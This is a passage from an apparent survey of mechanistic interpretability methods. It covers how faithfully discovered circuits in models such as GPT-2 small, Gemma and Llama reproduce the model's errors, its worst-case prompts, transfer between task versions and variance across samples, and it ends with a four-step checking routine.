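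| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The words that a feature directly promotes describe its direct effect on the output, so this test compares narrower with wider information. Adding direct effects hardly helped, and adding connections helped more. But the researchers had deliberately grouped features with similar activating text and similar promoted words, so information about direct effects was of little use for distinguishing them. The experiment is also small and preliminary, and even with all the information the ranking was far from perfect.

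The survey also describes SHIFT, which edits a classifier by switching off features in its circuit. In the main example, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person examined the 67 features in its circuit in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group the classifier had served worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, whereas switching off 55 random features left it at 24.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 18.2% to 50.0%. These results show that a person can use a circuit to choose a helpful edit, but they do not include a comparison with a narrower circuit.

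Some properties of steering are partly predictable without a circuit. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions that features write in the residual stream. The similarity between a feature's direction and those of its neighbours helped predict how much steering the feature needed, with a rank correlation of up to 0.546 in absolute value.

Predicting the effect of several interventions together requires information about how they interact, as well as the effect of each one. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a test with 1,024 combinations of 16 steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B. Predictions that treated each direction separately scored 0.587 for how well they ranked the combinations by their effect on exam-style questions. Including interactions between pairs of directions raised the score to 0.779.

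## Testing the circuit on the model's errors and on new prompts

A circuit can mispredict a model on new prompts even when nobody has pruned or edited anything. Most tests average over prompts that the model mostly gets right, so a circuit can pass them while missing the parts that matter only on unusual prompts.

Suppose the invented model has another component, Z, which writes −3.0 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest. The model scores 2.5 on 99 prompts and −0.5 on the last one, where it gives the wrong answer, so its average is 2.47. The circuit {A, B} scores 2.5 on every prompt. Its normalised faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (2.47 − 0.5) = 1.02, which is almost perfect, but the circuit gives the right answer on the one prompt that the model gets wrong. It can't explain that error because it leaves out Z.

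### Agreement on right answers and on errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues sort the prompts by whether the intact model answers correctly, then calculate two scores:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

The circuit {A, B} has a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%. On tasks with more than two possible answers, the circuit and the model disagree if they give different wrong answers.

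GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore match the model on 99.1% of them without reproducing any of its errors. The table shows how four IOI circuits performed with two kinds of replacement value.

| Circuit | Size | Right answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Right answers, resampling | Errors, resampling |
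|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

The objective in all three automated searches was to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong, so the gap doesn't come from rewarding right answers. EAP-IG did best on errors, but its circuit has 16 times as many edges as ACDC's.

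The gap may exist because only 1% of the search prompts were errors. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in ACDC's search. Agreement between circuit and model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared where errors were common. Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

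### Close calls

Models tend to make errors when their top two answers have similar logits, and in these cases a slight difference between circuit and model can change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correctly answered prompt on which the gap between the model's top two answers was the same to within 0.1 logits.

On IOI, the gap between how often a circuit reproduced the model's right answers and how often it reproduced the model's errors remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation. With mean ablation, the published circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. For EAP-IG's circuit, the gap fell from 57 percentage points to 40. The published circuit's average logit difference was close to the model's (normalised faithfulness 0.956), so its failure to reproduce errors doesn't come from favouring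 the right name too strongly overall.

On some other tasks, matching removed the gap. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers on ARC-Challenge, but only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of the errors. The circuit was therefore unreliable on close answers, whether the model was right or wrong. For Gemma-2 2B on an easier set of science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

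A small gap can also mean that the circuit reproduces both right answers and errors poorly. On the docstring task, switching from mean ablation to resampling reduced the published circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. With mean ablation, EAP-IG's docstring circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%).

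### Extending the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues next looked for parts missing from the published IOI circuit. They treated each head at each kind of position in the sentence as a separate node, which gave 3,574 possible additions. They used gradients to shortlist nodes, then tested these by running the circuit. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised both extra nodes and any substantial loss of correct agreement.

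The search added 63 nodes. The researchers tested the extended circuit on 26,000 prompts not used in the search, 225 of which the model got wrong. They compared this circuit with circuits that had similar but randomly chosen additions, and with the published circuit plus a constant shift towards the repeated name.

| Circuit | Right answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.3% | 14.2% |
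| With the 63 selected nodes | 98.9% | 75.1% |
| With random additions (median) | – | 29.3% |
| With a constant shift towards the repeated name | 98.9% | 20.4% |

Part of the improvement comes from having a larger circuit, since adding random nodes doubled error agreement. But the best random extension reached only 41.3%. The constant shift did much worse than the selected nodes while losing as many right answers, so the selected nodes must help determine which prompts the model gets wrong.

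The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.12 percentage points. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, compared with 0.41 on the original test. A 0.85-point drop on the original test would have meant losing about 219 right answers, more than the 137 errors gained. With resampling, the extension raised agreement on both right answers (from 91.4% to 97.7%) and errors (from 40.9% to 60.9%).

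Zhang and colleagues traced two indirect ways in which the added nodes produce errors. In the first, information about the object in the sentence alters what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", for example, the name movers then copy "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Feeding the altered signal into the name movers' queries in the published circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object information with that from a prompt about a snack restored the right answer on 107. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared.

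The second route starts with five heads in the first layer, which write at the correct name. Together with later MLP blocks, they change the keys that the name movers use to find that name. Changing these keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had traced only the name movers' queries, so their search could not have found this route. A search for direct effects would also have missed it, because the five heads write at an earlier word.

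### The worst prompts

The object in the sentence also mattered in an earlier search for prompts on which circuits fail badly. For three published circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
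|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the IOI prompts on which the circuit performed worst involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their prompts used only eight different objects, so other objects may cause similar failures.

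The docstring failures had a different pattern. Seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which included a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. This is an example of spoofing, and it shows that parts outside the circuit can strongly affect the answer, but not that the model relies on them for the clean prompt. Mixing the prompts freely makes spoofing more likely, because the two prompts in an IOI pair can differ in object and place as well as names. This may partly explain the high averages in the table.

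The greater-than circuit did better. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matched the model's. These pairs combined a late starting year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted year of 01, which makes nearly every answer valid.

How many prompts does a worst-case test need? If researchers draw n prompts at random and take the largest divergence, the chance that it is at least as high as the true percentile p is

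confidence = 1 − pⁿ

For the 95th percentile, 59 prompts give 95% confidence, since the chance that all of them fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. The 99th percentile takes 299 prompts. This calculation is a special case of a formula that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove. It applies only to independent prompts from the same source, so it doesn't cover wordings or objects that the source never produces.

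### Transfer between versions of a task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. It covers four tasks in 32 versions that differ in complexity, grammar or subject matter. For each version, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran each circuit on related versions and counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded what random variation between test prompts could explain.

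| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect results on that task. In it, the model gets a list of objects and the boxes they are in, and has to output the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

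When transfer between two sets of prompts works in only one direction, the larger set may need everything the smaller set needs and more, or the two may use partly different mechanisms. Edge overlap barely predicts which pairs transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

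Mixing the versions into one dataset can hide the problem. In Llama-3.1, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, which was about the same as or better than each task's own circuit. Only 28% of its edges were in both of the separate circuits, while 70% were in just one. Such a circuit may be useful for preserving both abilities, but it is less useful for removing one of them, because it doesn't show which edges belong to which task.

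The researchers therefore propose grouping prompts by the edges that matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by running each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

### Changing only the words

A model may use the same mechanism on different prompts even when the circuits found for them differ. In the copying task from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC found different circuits for common and rare words, but the edges it found for only one frequency band also helped on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, adding one band's specific edges to those shared by all bands raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others.

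The researchers also tested this without using the circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt and put it into another prompt, from either the same band or a different one. In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, the transplanted stream determined the answer at least 94% of the time in both cases. This makes separate mechanisms for common and rare words unlikely.

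Circuits sometimes still transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. On subject–verb agreement, circuits found on more common words transferred better in four of the five models, so a circuit found on rare words isn't always the safer choice.

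The search method mattered much more than word frequency. In the same four models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy on copying, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to keep about half of the accuracy. However, the researchers built its circuits from the highest-scoring edges, which may not form a connected route from input to output. Building the circuit outwards from the logits, as Hanna and colleagues do, might have given better results.

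### Three kinds of variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three ways in which results vary between prompts:

- **Resampling variance:** the search returns a different circuit for a new sample of the same kind of prompt.
- **Rephrasing variance:** the search returns a different circuit when the wording changes.
- **Sample-wise variance:** one circuit is much more faithful on some prompts than on others.

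Resampling variance arises because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, while for EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify the strongest edges, but edges near the cutoff can easily change rank.

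A better estimate can reduce this variation. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as though the activation changed at a constant rate. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change that occurs at that step:

score = Σ gradient at step k × change in the activation during step k

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 and then to 4, and the gradient is 1 during the first step and 0 during the second. The true effect is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives (3 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 3. When both methods were run on several samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

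Rephrased prompts are harder to deal with because the circuit can change with the wording. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when they patched it on another. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers every wording of a task, and that nobody can reliably predict the effect of steering a circuit on untested wordings.

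Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and found that paraphrasing was less disruptive than resampling. They resampled by bootstrap, drawing a dataset of the original size with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| What changes between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
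|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for whole datasets, which can average out differences between individual prompts. They also didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the last row covers fewer tasks than the others. Many of their circuits were very small and inaccurate. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The instability of such circuits is therefore weak evidence about larger circuits that match the model.

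Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless, because the most extreme scores come from dividing by a number close to zero, as with Wu and Barez's marketing questions. A less extreme score can come with a larger difference between the circuit and the model. If switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 21, although the changes differ by only 0.2. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.4, the circuit scores 0.5, but the changes differ by 0.4.

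When a model's preference between "is" and "are" barely changes as the subject goes from singular to plural, it is better to report the plain difference as well as the ratio than to ignore the prompts. The model is either nearly undecided on these prompts or wrong about one of the two subjects. A small discrepancy between the circuit and the model can then change the answer, and error agreement is most informative here.

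### A checking routine

These results suggest four checks before relying on a circuit:

1. **Fresh samples.** Repeat the search on new samples and compare the circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and, tentatively, an average overlap above 0.8. For slow methods such as ACDC, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three separate runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.
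2. **Reworded prompts.** Find a circuit for each template or version of the task, run it on all the others, and report every result. An average would hide transfer that works in only one direction.
3. **Worst cases.** Examine the prompts with the largest divergence for something they have in common, such as a type of object. Then write new prompts with that property, to check that the pattern isn't a coincidence.
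4. **Error cases.** Sort the prompts by the intact model's answers, and report correct and error agreement at several circuit sizes, along with the number of errors. With only seven errors, a single prompt changes error agreement by 14 percentage points.

None of these checks removes anything from the circuit or the model. An engineer who plans to prune can also repeat the completeness test on the reworded prompts, the worst cases and the errors.
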